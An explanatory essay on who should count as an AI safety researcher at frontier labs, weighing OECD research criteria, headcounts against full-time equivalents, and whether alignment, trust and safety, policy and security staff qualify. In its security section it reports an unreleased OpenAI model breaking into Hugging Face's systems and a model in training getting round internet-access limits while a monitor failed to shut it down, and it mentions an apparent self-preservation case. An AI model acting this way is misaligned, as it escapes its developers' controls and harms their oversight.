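# Who counts as an AI safety researcher at a frontier AI company

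## What a count of safety researchers has to decide

AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some work at universities and non-profits, and others work at the companies that build the most advanced systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The job has no agreed definition, and estimates of how many people do it at a given company vary widely.

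Two counts of safety staff at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, differ more than tenfold. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit the company that April, estimated that about 16 people working on "AGI safety" remained there, out of about 30 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an autonomous system that can do the most valuable work humans now do. Goldman described AGI safety as techniques for keeping such a future system from posing catastrophic or existential danger. The second count, from May 2026, was about 200 people working on safety. Field (2026), in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, reported it from the court battle between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, where Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, described the company's safety groups.

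Some of the gap is presumably due to hiring, since the estimates are 21 months apart and the company was growing fast. But the two men also counted different groups. Kolter's list included staff who work on guardrails, on written rules for the model's behaviour and on investigations. Kokotajlo's 16 left out the people working on the safety of OpenAI's current models, whom Goldman mentions separately. Even the 30 from before the resignations would be less than a sixth of 200. Working out how much of the gap is growth would take a 2026 count using Kokotajlo's definition or a 2024 count using Kolter's.

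People use such numbers mostly to judge whether a company's staffing matches what it says about risk. Kokotajlo offered the drop from 30 to 16 as a sign that OpenAI was turning towards products. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson used a rough estimate of staffing to argue that the industry puts only a tiny fraction as much into safety as into making AI more powerful. Others want to know how fast the field is growing. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tallied organisations for this purpose, and one reader there objected that it included Google DeepMind but left out Anthropic and OpenAI. A slightly odd definition can still give a useful estimate of growth if the analyst keeps it the same every year, but a comparison between companies is misleading if the definition fits one company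 better than another.

### Frontier developers

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. "Most capable" is vague, but SB 53, a transparency law California enacted in September 2025, sets a numerical threshold. It defines a frontier model as one that was trained on broad data, can serve a wide range of tasks, and took more than 10^26 (a hundred million billion billion) computing operations to train. That total includes fine-tuning and other later training, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The developer is whoever "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, as quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

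This identifies companies well enough but helps less with staff, because the people who do the work may be employed elsewhere in the same corporate group. Google DeepMind is part of Google, and its AGI Safety and Alignment Team describes itself as the lab's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Part of the team's work is the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's rules for handling severe risks from its models. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that much of this work used to happen inside the team and now involves "a huge number of teams across Google". Counting only Google DeepMind staff would miss some of those people, but including them means finding them among the staff of a far larger company.

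### Kinds of staff

People disagree about whether a wide range of jobs at a lab count as safety research, though almost everyone agrees about the clearest cases on either side.

Alignment staff try to make a model pursue the goals and follow the values its developers intend. According to Anthropic's *Research* page, the company's alignment team studies the risks of AI models and looks for ways to keep future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless". At Google DeepMind, alignment staff do quite different kinds of work. The Deep Alignment group works with the staff who build Gemini, Google's main model, to get the group's methods into the product. Amplified Oversight researchers study how a weak overseer could supervise a much stronger AI system, mostly through experiments in which AI systems debate. The causal alignment researchers work on theory and have proved that any generally competent agent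 must have learned a model of its world.

Interpretability researchers study how a model works internally. Anthropic treats this as a foundation for safety, and Google DeepMind also has a language model interpretability team. Some of that team's work looks like another department's job. Team members worked on probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, and helped build them into Gemini's defences against misuse.

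Dangerous-capability evaluators test whether a model could do something seriously harmful, such as help with a biological weapon, break into computer networks or evade the people monitoring it. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team has done much of this work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that it still exists. Red-teamers do a related job, attacking or probing a model to find dangerous behaviour or weak defences. A team's name is a poor guide to which job it does. Anthropic says its Frontier Red Team analyses what frontier models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems, which sounds at least as much like capability evaluation as red-teaming.

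Safeguards staff build the filters, monitors and other measures that stop misuse of a model after its public release. OpenAI's safety systems team, which Kolter described as working on guardrails and evaluations, belongs in this group at least partly. Trust and safety staff enforce the usage rules, which includes investigating accounts and abuse. Kolter counted investigations teams among OpenAI's safety groups.

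"Policy" can refer to different kinds of work at these companies. OpenAI's model policy team develops the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Public-policy staff deal with governments and legislation. Security staff protect the company's models and computers from theft and intrusion, and their work increasingly involves the models themselves. Google's security teams, for example, helped the AGI Safety and Alignment Team build monitoring for the AI agents that Google uses internally.

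Other staff make and sell the models. Pretraining staff run the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training staff then shape how the model behaves and how useful it is. Product staff turn the result into apps and services. Most of this is capabilities work, which mainly makes models able to do more or do it better. Post-training is harder to classify because it also does a lot to determine how safely a model acts. Shah and Farquhar's team has published research on how supervised fine-tuning, a post-training step in which a model learns from example answers, drives Gemini's safety properties.

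The companies' websites don't draw these lines. Under the heading *Research and releases*, OpenAI collects 56 items about its efforts to understand, align and secure AI. They include research on whether a model's written-out reasoning helps its overseers, new protections for teenagers, and an investigation of covert influence operations. They also include a report on how coding agents are speeding up OpenAI's own research, though that report is hard to call safety work in the ordinary sense. Anthropic likewise presents a team that studies AI's effects on work and productivity next to its alignment team. This is reasonable for pages meant to present the companies' research, but counting every contributor to them as a safety researcher would give a very generous total.

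### Headcount, working time and shares

After sorting the jobs, whoever is counting still has to choose a unit. Headcount is the number of people who do the work, whatever share of their time it takes. Full-time equivalent (FTE) expresses the time they spend on it as a number of full-time people. Ten people who each spend 30% of their time on safety make a headcount of ten but three FTEs (10 × 0.3).

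Part-time work also makes a headcount depend on how much safety work a person must do to be counted. The same ten people count as ten safety researchers if any safety work qualifies, but as none if the minimum is half of a person's time. The FTE figure is three in both cases, which is a good reason to prefer it, but an outsider can rarely see how people at a lab divide their time. In the comments on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, its author said that the fraction of staff time spent on AI safety at each non-technical organisation was a guess, and that some of the guesses might be too high, which would inflate any FTE figure based on them.

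Government statisticians have long dealt with this problem. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a guide to measuring research and development, defines headcount and full-time equivalent (FTE) separately. It also distinguishes a body's own employees from outside contributors, which matters at the labs because their researchers also advise outside projects. Google DeepMind's safety team, for example, reports advising on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. The people who did that work are not Google employees, but the hours Google's researchers spent advising them should count in an FTE figure.

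Many published claims are shares, in which the numerator is the number of safety staff, in heads or FTEs, and the denominator is the size of the group the analyst compares them to. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026, according to Palazzolo (2026), in *OpenAI*, so Kolter's 200 come to about 4.4% of the company. If, purely for illustration, 1,500 of those employees were researchers and engineers, dividing 200 by 1,500 would give 13%. That share would be wrong if some of the 200 were investigators or policy writers, because they would be counted in the numerator but not in the denominator. Both numbers have to follow the same rules about who belongs, and they should come from about the same date.

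The denominator can also be the safety staff at an earlier date. The "nearly half" in the headline on Goldman's article refers to 14 departures out of 30, or 47%. That figure measures turnover, not the share of OpenAI's workforce that did safety work. Olson instead pooled OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. Mentat complained that Olson's column did not define a safety role, and that alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. The complaint is fair, and it applies to most such figures, including OpenAI's 200.

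### The three decisions

Anyone who counts safety researchers has to decide, for each member of staff, whether the person is a researcher, whether their work is safety work, and what evidence to use when either answer is unclear. These decisions make up an inclusion rule, a stated test for who enters the count.

When counting safety researchers, it is easy to overlook the question of who qualifies as a researcher. Goldman's article uses "staff", "staffers" and "researchers" for what seems to be one group of people at OpenAI. The OECD's manual separates researchers from technicians and supporting staff, even when all of them contribute directly to the same project. Many people at a lab are borderline cases, such as an engineer who maintains the software for an experiment or a specialist who drafts a passage of the Model Spec. A count of researchers can leave them out even if their work matters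 a great deal for safety.

The sources of OpenAI's two figures differ on what counts as safety. Kolter chairs a four-person panel that can halt OpenAI's releases, and said of its remit in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that "we're not just talking about existential concerns here". The panel's concerns range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health. Kokotajlo was talking about the dangers of future AGI. A narrow count includes only researchers working on severe or existential risks from advanced AI, while a broad count adds staff who work on present-day harms, safeguards, policy or security. Neither count is simply correct. Prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun think fears about AGI are overblown, and someone who agrees with them has little reason to care about the narrow figure.

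Outsiders usually have to rely on job titles, team lists, published papers or descriptions of duties, which can conflict for the same person. After OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than humans, some members moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects, Kokotajlo told Goldman. A count based on team names would have left them out, even though their work still qualified.

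A hypothetical engineer spends 60% of the week maintaining misuse detectors and the rest making a chat product respond faster. A narrow count excludes the engineer. A broad count of safety staff includes the engineer as one head or 0.6 FTE, but a broad count of safety researchers might not, since maintaining a detector is arguably engineering. If the only public information about the engineer is a job title that doesn't mention safety, an outsider who relies on titles will exclude the engineer under all these definitions.

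## What makes a member of staff a researcher

The Frascati Manual, a worldwide standard for research statistics, comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The 2015 edition first defines research, then defines researchers by the tasks they perform in a research project, so the word "researcher" in a contract is weak evidence that someone is one. The definition covers every field from plant genetics to music, and it doesn't address whether a project concerns safety.

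### The five criteria

The OECD defines research and experimental development (R&D) as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to find new applications for what people already know. An activity must meet all five of the OECD's criteria. It must be novel, which for a company means the findings are new to it and not already in use in its industry. It must be creative, which rules out routine changes to a product. The outcome, or at least the time and money needed to reach it, must be uncertain at the start. The work must be systematic, with a plan, a budget and records. The results must be transferable or reproducible, so that other researchers could use them.

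Suppose an alignment team tests whether a new training method makes a model less likely to deceive its users. No other company uses the method, the idea behind it is original, and it may well fail. The team has a budget of computing time and writes up its findings. This work meets all five criteria even if the method fails, because the OECD accepts negative results. The OECD also accepts secret research if the company records the results for its own researchers. People at a lab who write only internal reports can therefore be researchers, though outsiders may never know about them.

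Much of the work at a lab is writing software, which is harder to classify. The OECD treats a software project as R&D only if it depends on a scientific or technological advance and aims to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty. Designing a more efficient algorithm with new techniques qualifies, but routine maintenance and building an application with known methods and existing tools do not.

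### Researchers, technicians and supporting staff

The OECD divides people who work on R&D into three classes. Researchers are "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge". Technicians apply existing concepts and methods to technical tasks, normally under researchers' supervision. Other supporting staff, such as secretaries, clerks and craftsmen, take part in research projects or directly support them.

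The OECD counts support staff as R&D personnel only if their work is directly connected to the research. An accountant who manages one research team's budget counts, but an accountant in a general branch that serves many teams doesn't. People who work in canteens, central libraries or central computer departments don't count either. The OECD also leaves out anyone who spends less than 10% of a working year, or about 20 days, on R&D.

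A person's job title, education, seniority or employment status doesn't determine whether they are a researcher or a technician. A technician with only a secondary education may do a researcher's tasks, and someone with a researcher's contract may do a technician's tasks on a particular project. Classifying people by their tasks is sensible, but the OECD's lists of typical tasks overlap. The researchers' list includes developing software, the technicians' list includes preparing computer programs, and both include experiments, tests and analyses. The two roles differ mostly in responsibility. Researchers run the project and technicians usually carry out their directions, but an outsider can seldom see who is doing which.

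Managers count as researchers if they plan and manage the scientific and technical side of researchers' work. Those who deal mainly with money, personnel and general administration are supporting staff, as long as their work directly serves research. Doctoral students who take part in R&D also count as researchers. The OECD treats them as internal personnel if the organisation pays them for this work, and as external personnel if they do research for the organisation with outside funding or none. It does not count students who conduct only independent research.

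External personnel include self-employed consultants and employees of other firms, if the organisation manages their work and fully integrates them into its own projects. The OECD recommends reporting them separately from employees. When an organisation commissions research from another firm, the people who carry it out count as that firm's R&D personnel.

### Six hard cases

Under the OECD's rules, a research engineer who builds training infrastructure for an alignment team counts as R&D personnel because the engineer provides a dedicated computing service to research projects. Inventing a way to train many versions of a model at once, when nobody was sure it would work, is a researcher's task, while assembling known tools to the team's specifications is a technician's task. Many engineers presumably do both in the same month, and the definitions don't specify how to classify them.

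An engineer's place in the company also matters. In early 2025 Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team had a small engineering group that supported infrastructure for the team's own researchers, and those engineers qualify. Engineers elsewhere at Google who maintained the general tools the team relied on wouldn't qualify on that basis, even if the research depended on both groups equally, because central computing services are indirect support.

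A manager who no longer runs experiments is still a researcher if they help decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. If meetings about pay, hiring and budgets have replaced that work, the manager counts as supporting staff. For managers who do some of both, an analyst has only the word "mainly" as a guide. It's also unclear how far up the hierarchy managers should count as researchers. A chief scientist who approves the alignment team's plans once a quarter arguably manages alignment research, but probably spends fewer than 20 days a year doing so.

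Whether a programme manager counts as a researcher depends on the job. Someone who keeps the schedule, arranges contracts and finds computing time for one alignment team is supporting staff, like a dedicated accountant. Someone in a central office that coordinates dozens of projects across the company probably isn't R&D personnel. But the OECD lists planning and managing research projects among the core R&D tasks, and a programme manager who chooses the research questions is a researcher despite the title.

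Labs also pay outsiders to red-team their models. An outside red-teamer who works on the lab's own project, under the lab's management, is external R&D personnel. This person would be a researcher if they devised new kinds of attack, but working through a list someone else designed is closer to a technician's job. If the lab hires a firm to test the model and send back a report, the red-teamer belongs in the firm's count. The OECD's manual doesn't address people who attack a model in the hope of a prize, or who chat with it for a few hours for a small fee. Its nearest rule excludes volunteers who are subjects in clinical trials, and the 20-day minimum would exclude most such red-teamers anyway. A busier red-teamer who works for three labs in a year could appear in all three headcounts, so adding the headcounts could count one person three times.

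A paper on a subject other than AI safety shows how much an outsider can contribute. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyses more than half a million messages that academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Chris Liao, the first author, is at the University of California, Berkeley, and is a paid contractor at OpenAI. Aaron Chatterji has posts at both Duke University and OpenAI. Liao looks like a clear case of an external researcher, and a count of only OpenAI's payroll would omit the paper's first author.

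A fellow on a six-month placement who designs and runs experiments is a researcher, since the OECD disregards seniority and type of contract. A full-time fellow adds half an FTE to the year's total. Whether the fellow is internal or external is less obvious. The closest guidance is the OECD's rules for students and grant holders, which it wrote mainly for universities. By analogy, a fellow funded by the lab is internal and one funded by a foundation is external, while a fellow who only uses a desk at the lab for an independent project doesn't count.

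Placements also make a headcount depend on its date. If a lab takes 20 fellows from January to June and none afterwards, a count in March includes 20 people whom a count in December does not include. If it instead takes a second group of 20 from July to December, it has 20 fellows on any given day but 40 over the year. The OECD prefers a count on a fixed date, partly because a total over the year is prone to double counting.

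An engineer who runs a finished evaluation on each new model may not be doing research. The OECD excludes routine tests from R&D, even when R&D staff carry them out. In its medical example, ordinary blood tests aren't R&D, but a special programme of blood tests for patients on a new drug is. An evaluation that the lab designed last year and now runs unchanged looks like the ordinary blood tests, so the engineer would not count as R&D staff, even as a technician.

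Testing a new AI model is rather like testing a new drug. The OECD's Frascati Manual counts the first three phases of clinical trials, which come before approval, as research and development (R&D). It also normally counts tests of a prototype while the main aim is to improve it, but excludes prototypes that a company builds just to obtain a technical or legal certification. An engineer who tests models therefore has a decent claim to be an R&D technician if the developers use the scores to change the model, but a weak one if the scores only go into a report at release. Working out why a score was unexpected could itself be research. A count that follows the manual can still leave out someone who checks every model for dangerous abilities, even though that person may do more for safety than many researchers do.

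### Uninformative job titles

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the title "member of technical staff" for researchers and engineers alike, so the title reveals almost nothing about a person's tasks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in 2023 that the company didn't want to "bucket people into researchers and engineers", according to *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*. The same article quotes Anthropic's careers page as saying that "engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering". If that's accurate, the vague title fits the work, and an analyst who drew a sharp line between the two groups would be inventing it.

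The title "member of technical staff" also doesn't show how senior someone is or what they work on. One person who took it at Anthropic had been chief technology officer at Workday, a business software company, according to the headline *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, left his post as Anthropic's chief product officer to join the technical staff of its Labs group, which works on the coding tool Claude Code. The technical committee page of AAIF, an industry body concerned with AI agents, describes Anthropic's representative only as "Member of Technical Staff". It lists Microsoft's representative as a partner software engineer and Google's as a technical product manager, so a reader can at least guess what those two do.

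Longer job titles don't always show whether someone is a researcher. Anthropic's posting for a *Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team* is in the category "AI Research & Engineering", so the title and the category both combine research and engineering, which a count needs to separate. ("Staff" here is a seniority grade.) The description is more useful. The team wants to build an AI scientist, a system that can solve the long reasoning problems involved in advancing science. That work is almost certainly R&D, but whether the new engineer will be a researcher or a technician depends on how much of it they direct.

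Google DeepMind separates research scientists from research engineers. When its AGI Safety and Alignment Team advertised for both in early 2025, it encouraged software engineers with some machine-learning experience to apply for the engineering role. It didn't require a PhD for either. An analyst could count only the scientists there, but couldn't use job titles to identify an equivalent group among Anthropic's members of technical staff. Comparing the two companies this way would mostly reflect how they name jobs.

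### Researchers only, or everyone the research depends on

The best reason to count only researchers is that they decide what to investigate and how. A total that includes schedulers and accountants is a poor measure of how many people at a lab could think of a new way to supervise models, or find the flaw in an argument that a model is safe. A company also can't raise a count of researchers by assigning more administrators to its safety teams.

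Experiments on large models take a lot of engineering, and a researcher with nobody to keep the training runs going may finish few of them. Anthropic has told applicants that all its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author. Labs may also divide the same work differently. If ten researchers at one lab write all their own code, while five researchers at another work with five engineers, the two groups might produce equally good research, but counting only researchers would make the first lab's effort look twice as large.

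An invented alignment team shows how much a total can depend on who is counted. Ten members design and run experiments, and two managers direct the research. Of six research engineers, two develop new training methods and four carry out researchers' instructions. One programme manager works only for the team. Three outside red-teamers and two fellows on outside funding do research within the team's projects, and two engineers rerun finished evaluations purely for release reports. The team has 14 researchers on the payroll (10 + 2 + 2), or 19 with the red-teamers and fellows. Adding the other four research engineers and the programme manager gives 24 R&D personnel, and the two engineers who rerun evaluations bring the whole group to 26. A search for "researcher" in job titles might find ten people, or none if the company calls everyone a member of technical staff.

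The OECD's whole category of R&D personnel seems better for comparing labs, because it doesn't require separating researchers from technicians, a distinction some labs deliberately blur. It also excludes indirect support, whereas a count of everyone the research depends on would soon include most of the company. A count of researchers alone is better for narrower questions, such as how many people could lead a new project, but it requires knowing what tasks people do, which outsiders rarely know.

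Research at the labs now also depends on AI agents, which a headcount leaves out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI had earlier reported 3.1 workdays of agent time for each human workday, but this doesn't show a 3.1-fold rise in scientific output, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. eWeek also reports that, over a six-month period, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Under the OECD's rules, someone who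 spends all day directing agents is still a researcher, because planning and managing research is a researcher's task, but that person can never count as more than one FTE. A headcount therefore measures how many people direct and check the research, and it is becoming a worse guide to how much research gets done. Ten safety researchers with plenty of computing power for agents might do more than thirty with little. If a lab gave most of its agents to the people who work on capabilities, safety's share of the research effort could also fall while its share of the staff stayed constant.

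## Which harms and which jobs count as safety

Whether someone's work is about safety is a separate question from whether they are a researcher. It depends on which harms the work aims to prevent and on what the person does about them, and people often fail to separate these two criteria. A critic who says that content moderators aren't real safety staff may think that abusive messages are too minor a harm to count, or that moderating is too routine a job. The first reason would also rule out a scientist who studies abusive messages, while the second would allow the scientist but rule out a clerk who files paperwork about bioweapons.

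### Severe and existential risks

The narrowest common meaning of safety is protection from existential risk, the stated purpose of Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team. Kokotajlo used a slightly wider meaning when he complained in Fortune (2024) about the treatment of people "primarily focused on thinking about AGI safety and preparedness". The word "primarily" excludes anyone who thinks about these subjects as a sideline. At OpenAI, "preparedness" covers more than losing control of an AGI, because the company set up its Preparedness team in December 2023 to deal with catastrophic risks in general. The AI newsletter Obsolete, in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, lists the risks in the team's framework as cybersecurity, persuasion, a model's ability to act on its own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

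A chemical attack planned with a chatbot's help could kill thousands of people without threatening humanity as a whole. It is still practical for a narrow count to include people working on either kind of risk, because a team like Preparedness handles both and an outsider could hardly divide its staff between them.

The best argument for counting this work separately is that a company can't learn from a mistake it can't undo. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team in autumn 2026, made a similar point in an essay for The Atlantic. OpenAI releases systems and strengthens their safeguards when problems emerge, a practice it calls iterative deployment. "The time for trial and error is over," Robinson wrote, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Iterative deployment suits ordinary harms much better, because if a chatbot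 insults people, its maker can apologise and retrain it.

Companies may also have less commercial reason to work on the most extreme risks. One such risk is power-seeking, the tendency of an AI system to gather money or other resources as a step towards almost any goal. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) expected research on power-seeking to do relatively little for a company's reputation now, because most of the danger lies in future systems. Some of the remedies would also make products less capable. If an analyst counts the people who research extreme risks together with those who build content filters, the total could rise every year while research on extreme risks shrinks.

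### Large-scale misuse and accidents

Delaney and colleagues define safe AI development more broadly than alignment, as developing systems that are "unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks". The definition doesn't mention extinction or AGI, so people who disagree about both can still use it. Someone who thinks AI will never threaten humanity's survival may well worry that a model could help a criminal group attack hospitals.

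Delaney and colleagues used the definition to sort research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and found 80 relevant papers from January 2022 to July 2024. The largest category, with 31 papers, was enhancing human feedback, which means finding better ways to train models on people's judgements. Another 19 papers were about interpretability, 10 about keeping models reliable on unusual inputs, and 9 about safety evaluations. Only three directly targeted power-seeking, though they point out that much other safety research bears on it. Few people would count only those three as safety research, since interpretability could also reveal a model with dangerous goals, but the total depends heavily on whether work has to address a risk directly.

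The definition sets no threshold for "large-scale", so a fraud that takes ten dollars from each of a million people could count as large or minor, depending on the measure. The bigger difficulty for a headcount is that Delaney and colleagues left out fixes to systems already in use and technical measures that support governance, such as making models harder to steal. They also left out systemic safety, which means reducing risk by changing a system's surroundings, for example by using AI to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks.

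These exclusions concern jobs more than harms. Someone who stole a model could cause the large-scale misuse that the definition describes. Delaney and colleagues call the omitted work potentially valuable, and leaving it out made sense for a study of research into safe development. But an analyst who used their definition for a headcount would leave out many of the safeguards and security staff, without having decided that the harms those staff deal with are unimportant.

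### Present-day harms

The widest meaning of safety also covers harms that AI already does to individuals and groups, such as abuse, bias and bad effects on users. Delaney and colleagues mention a large body of work that tests models for privacy violations, stereotypes and hate speech, but they don't include it. Effects on users can be subtler. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew (2026). OpenAI said it would label the adverts and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig doubted that those promises would last, and argued that users had entrusted the chatbot with an "archive of human candor". A researcher who studied whether adverts distort a chatbot's advice would be working on a real harm that almost nobody would call existential.

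Some critics think the focus on existential risk is misplaced, and they have a good argument about evidence. Present-day harms have victims, and people can check whether a remedy works. Facial recognition, for example, is less accurate for people of colour, and an engineer can measure the error rate before and after a change. Nobody can measure how much a paper on supervising superhuman AI has reduced the chance of extinction. These critics would say that a count of safety staff that excludes bias researchers counts the wrong people, rather than applying a stricter standard.

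Critics also suspect that talk of catastrophe helps companies by making their products sound powerful. According to ifanr, a Chinese technology site, some commenters on the forum Hacker News suspected that Robinson's essay was guerrilla marketing for OpenAI's stock-market flotation. That was speculation, and a warning can be true even if it is good publicity. The argument about evidence is stronger, but it shows only that present-day work is easier to assess, not that it is more important. If a disaster would be irreversible, waiting until its victims can be counted is a poor way to set priorities.

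The widest meaning of safety is also hard to limit. A muddled chatbot answer has a bad effect on a user, but the person who fixes the problem is improving a product. A workable limit is to include only staff whose work is mainly meant to prevent harm to people. This includes researchers who study whether a chatbot encourages self-harm and excludes most people who make its answers clearer.

Some projects address all three kinds of harm. Research on robustness, which tries to keep a system reliable on inputs unlike its training data, could make facial recognition fairer to groups underrepresented in that data. It could also make chatbots harder to trick into explaining how to design a bioweapon. Google has also widened its Frontier Safety Framework, adding harmful manipulation as a risk in the third version and less severe risks, with lighter obligations, in a later revision.

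Even people whose goal is to prevent extinction now do much of their work on current products. Shah and Farquhar write that their team at Google DeepMind used to avoid working on Gemini's day-to-day priorities, which took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. The team now thinks that today's models are probably similar enough to future ones for progress on alignment to carry over. An analyst would put the team under present-day harms if they looked only at which models it works on, but under existential risk if they looked at why it chose its projects. Purpose seems the better test here, since the team picks projects that it expects to generalise to future systems. But a company could claim such a purpose for almost any work, so an analyst also needs evidence that the purpose affected which projects were chosen.

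### Trust and safety

Trust and safety staff review accounts flagged by automatic filters, suspend some of them, and trace groups of accounts used together for fraud or propaganda. This work arguably counts as safety because much of the misuse of a public chatbot comes through user accounts, and flagging someone who is planning a poisoning achieves little if nobody follows up.

The case against counting trust and safety staff is that most large internet companies employ them, and need more of them as their audience grows. If a chatbot's users and moderators both double, a count that includes moderators will rise even though no user is any safer, while a count of alignment researchers will stay the same. Trust and safety staff can therefore make up most of a broad count at a company with a popular product, and make the company look more careful than a rival that sells mainly to businesses.

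Suppose an investigator spends most of the week closing fraudulent accounts, but also invents and publishes a way to recognise accounts run by the same group. Closing accounts is enforcement, but developing the method could meet the OECD's criteria for research. A headcount would either overstate this research or leave it out, so it is better to use a full-time equivalent (FTE) figure, which counts only the share of time spent on research.

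Research shouldn't have to be published to count as safety work. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may withhold research on defences so that attackers can't learn from it, and the same applies to methods of catching fraudsters.

Investigating a model's behaviour can also be research. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers examine suspicious behaviour to find out whether a model meant harm, which they call model forensics. Shah and Farquhar report a case in which a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, but ambiguous instructions turned out to explain its behaviour. If this work counts as research, so should the work of an investigator who uses equally original methods to study people. Someone who develops a new way to catch fraudsters belongs in a broad count of safety researchers, while someone who develops a new way to find users seeking help with a biological weapon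 arguably belongs in a narrow one.

### Policy and governance

Some policy staff write rules for models or deal with legislators, while others study how companies and governments should handle advanced AI. OpenAI had a team for this last kind of work, called AGI Readiness, until October 2024. It was led by Miles Brundage, who had been at the company for more than six years. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, Brundage defined readiness roughly as being able to "safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern" increasingly capable AI.

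Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that readiness depends on a company's safety and security culture, how regulation affects its incentives, and how difficult safety is. If that's right, technical research is only part of what prevents a disaster. A lab might invent a reliable test for deception and then skip it before a rushed launch, unless a rule or a regulator prevents that. Alignment research can't replace the work of figuring out what those rules should be.

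A company's policy staff don't all want the same laws. If a lab hired ten lobbyists to defeat a safety bill, a count of safety researchers that included all policy staff would rise by ten. Excluding staff whose job is to represent the company's interests avoids this problem, but it also excludes any lobbyist who sincerely argues for stricter rules.

Economists are harder to place, but it seems better to leave them out and mention that they exist. Part of Brundage's team did economic research, and Fortune (2024) reports that this group moved under OpenAI's new chief economist when the company disbanded the rest of the team. Studying how AI affects jobs could help a government prepare for AGI, which explains why the economists were on a readiness team, and losing a job to AI is also a present-day harm. But counting everyone who studies such effects would stretch "safety" to cover a good deal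 of social policy.

The person who writes a model's behaviour rules has a stronger claim to count as a safety researcher. In constitutional AI, a training method that Delaney and colleagues include in their largest category of safety research, an AI model judges answers against a fixed document written by people. The document is as much a part of the method as the software, so it would be odd to count the engineer who runs the training but not the person who wrote the document. Such rules can also matter to people who worry about the distant future. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that his biggest criticisms of the second version of OpenAI's Model Spec concerned its long-term implications.

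Whether someone who writes a model's rules counts as a safety researcher depends largely on which rules they write and how. A passage on whether a model may resist being shut down concerns severe risk, while a passage on how frankly it should criticise a user's poem hardly concerns safety. The writer is doing research if they compare several wordings and measure how each changes the model's behaviour. If they only turn a committee's decisions into clear prose, they belong in a broad count of safety staff but not in a count of researchers.

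### Security

Security engineers at a lab protect, among other things, its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring. The second version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework set out which security measures Google should have in place as a model reaches various levels of dangerous capability. Google therefore officially treats protecting weights as part of managing severe risks from AI.

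Security staff also have to contain the models themselves. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone at OpenAI knowing, according to ifanr's account of Robinson's essay. OpenAI then strengthened its controls, but a model in training got round the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system was designed to shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff. Building better network limits and a working shutdown is security engineering, and it also addresses the danger that most concerns many alignment researchers, a model that acts against its developers' wishes.

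OpenAI's response to Robinson relied heavily on such work. The company said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). A count limited to alignment and interpretability would leave out many of the people who make those improvements.

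The main objection to including every security engineer is that it would credit companies for ordinary self-interest. Weights are also valuable trade secrets, so a lab that cared nothing about safety would still guard them. But Delaney and colleagues observe that the largest benefit of training on human feedback is a more helpful product, so a rule against commercially motivated work would also exclude a lot of the research that people call alignment.

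A better rule is to classify security engineers by what they protect. Someone who guards payroll records or office laptops doesn't count as safety staff. Someone who uses standard tools to control access to model weights belongs in a broad count, because the theft of a powerful model is a severe risk, but not in a narrow one, because the work isn't research. If the same engineer devises a new way to keep weights from leaving a data centre, that part of the job belongs in the narrow count too.

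### Red-teaming

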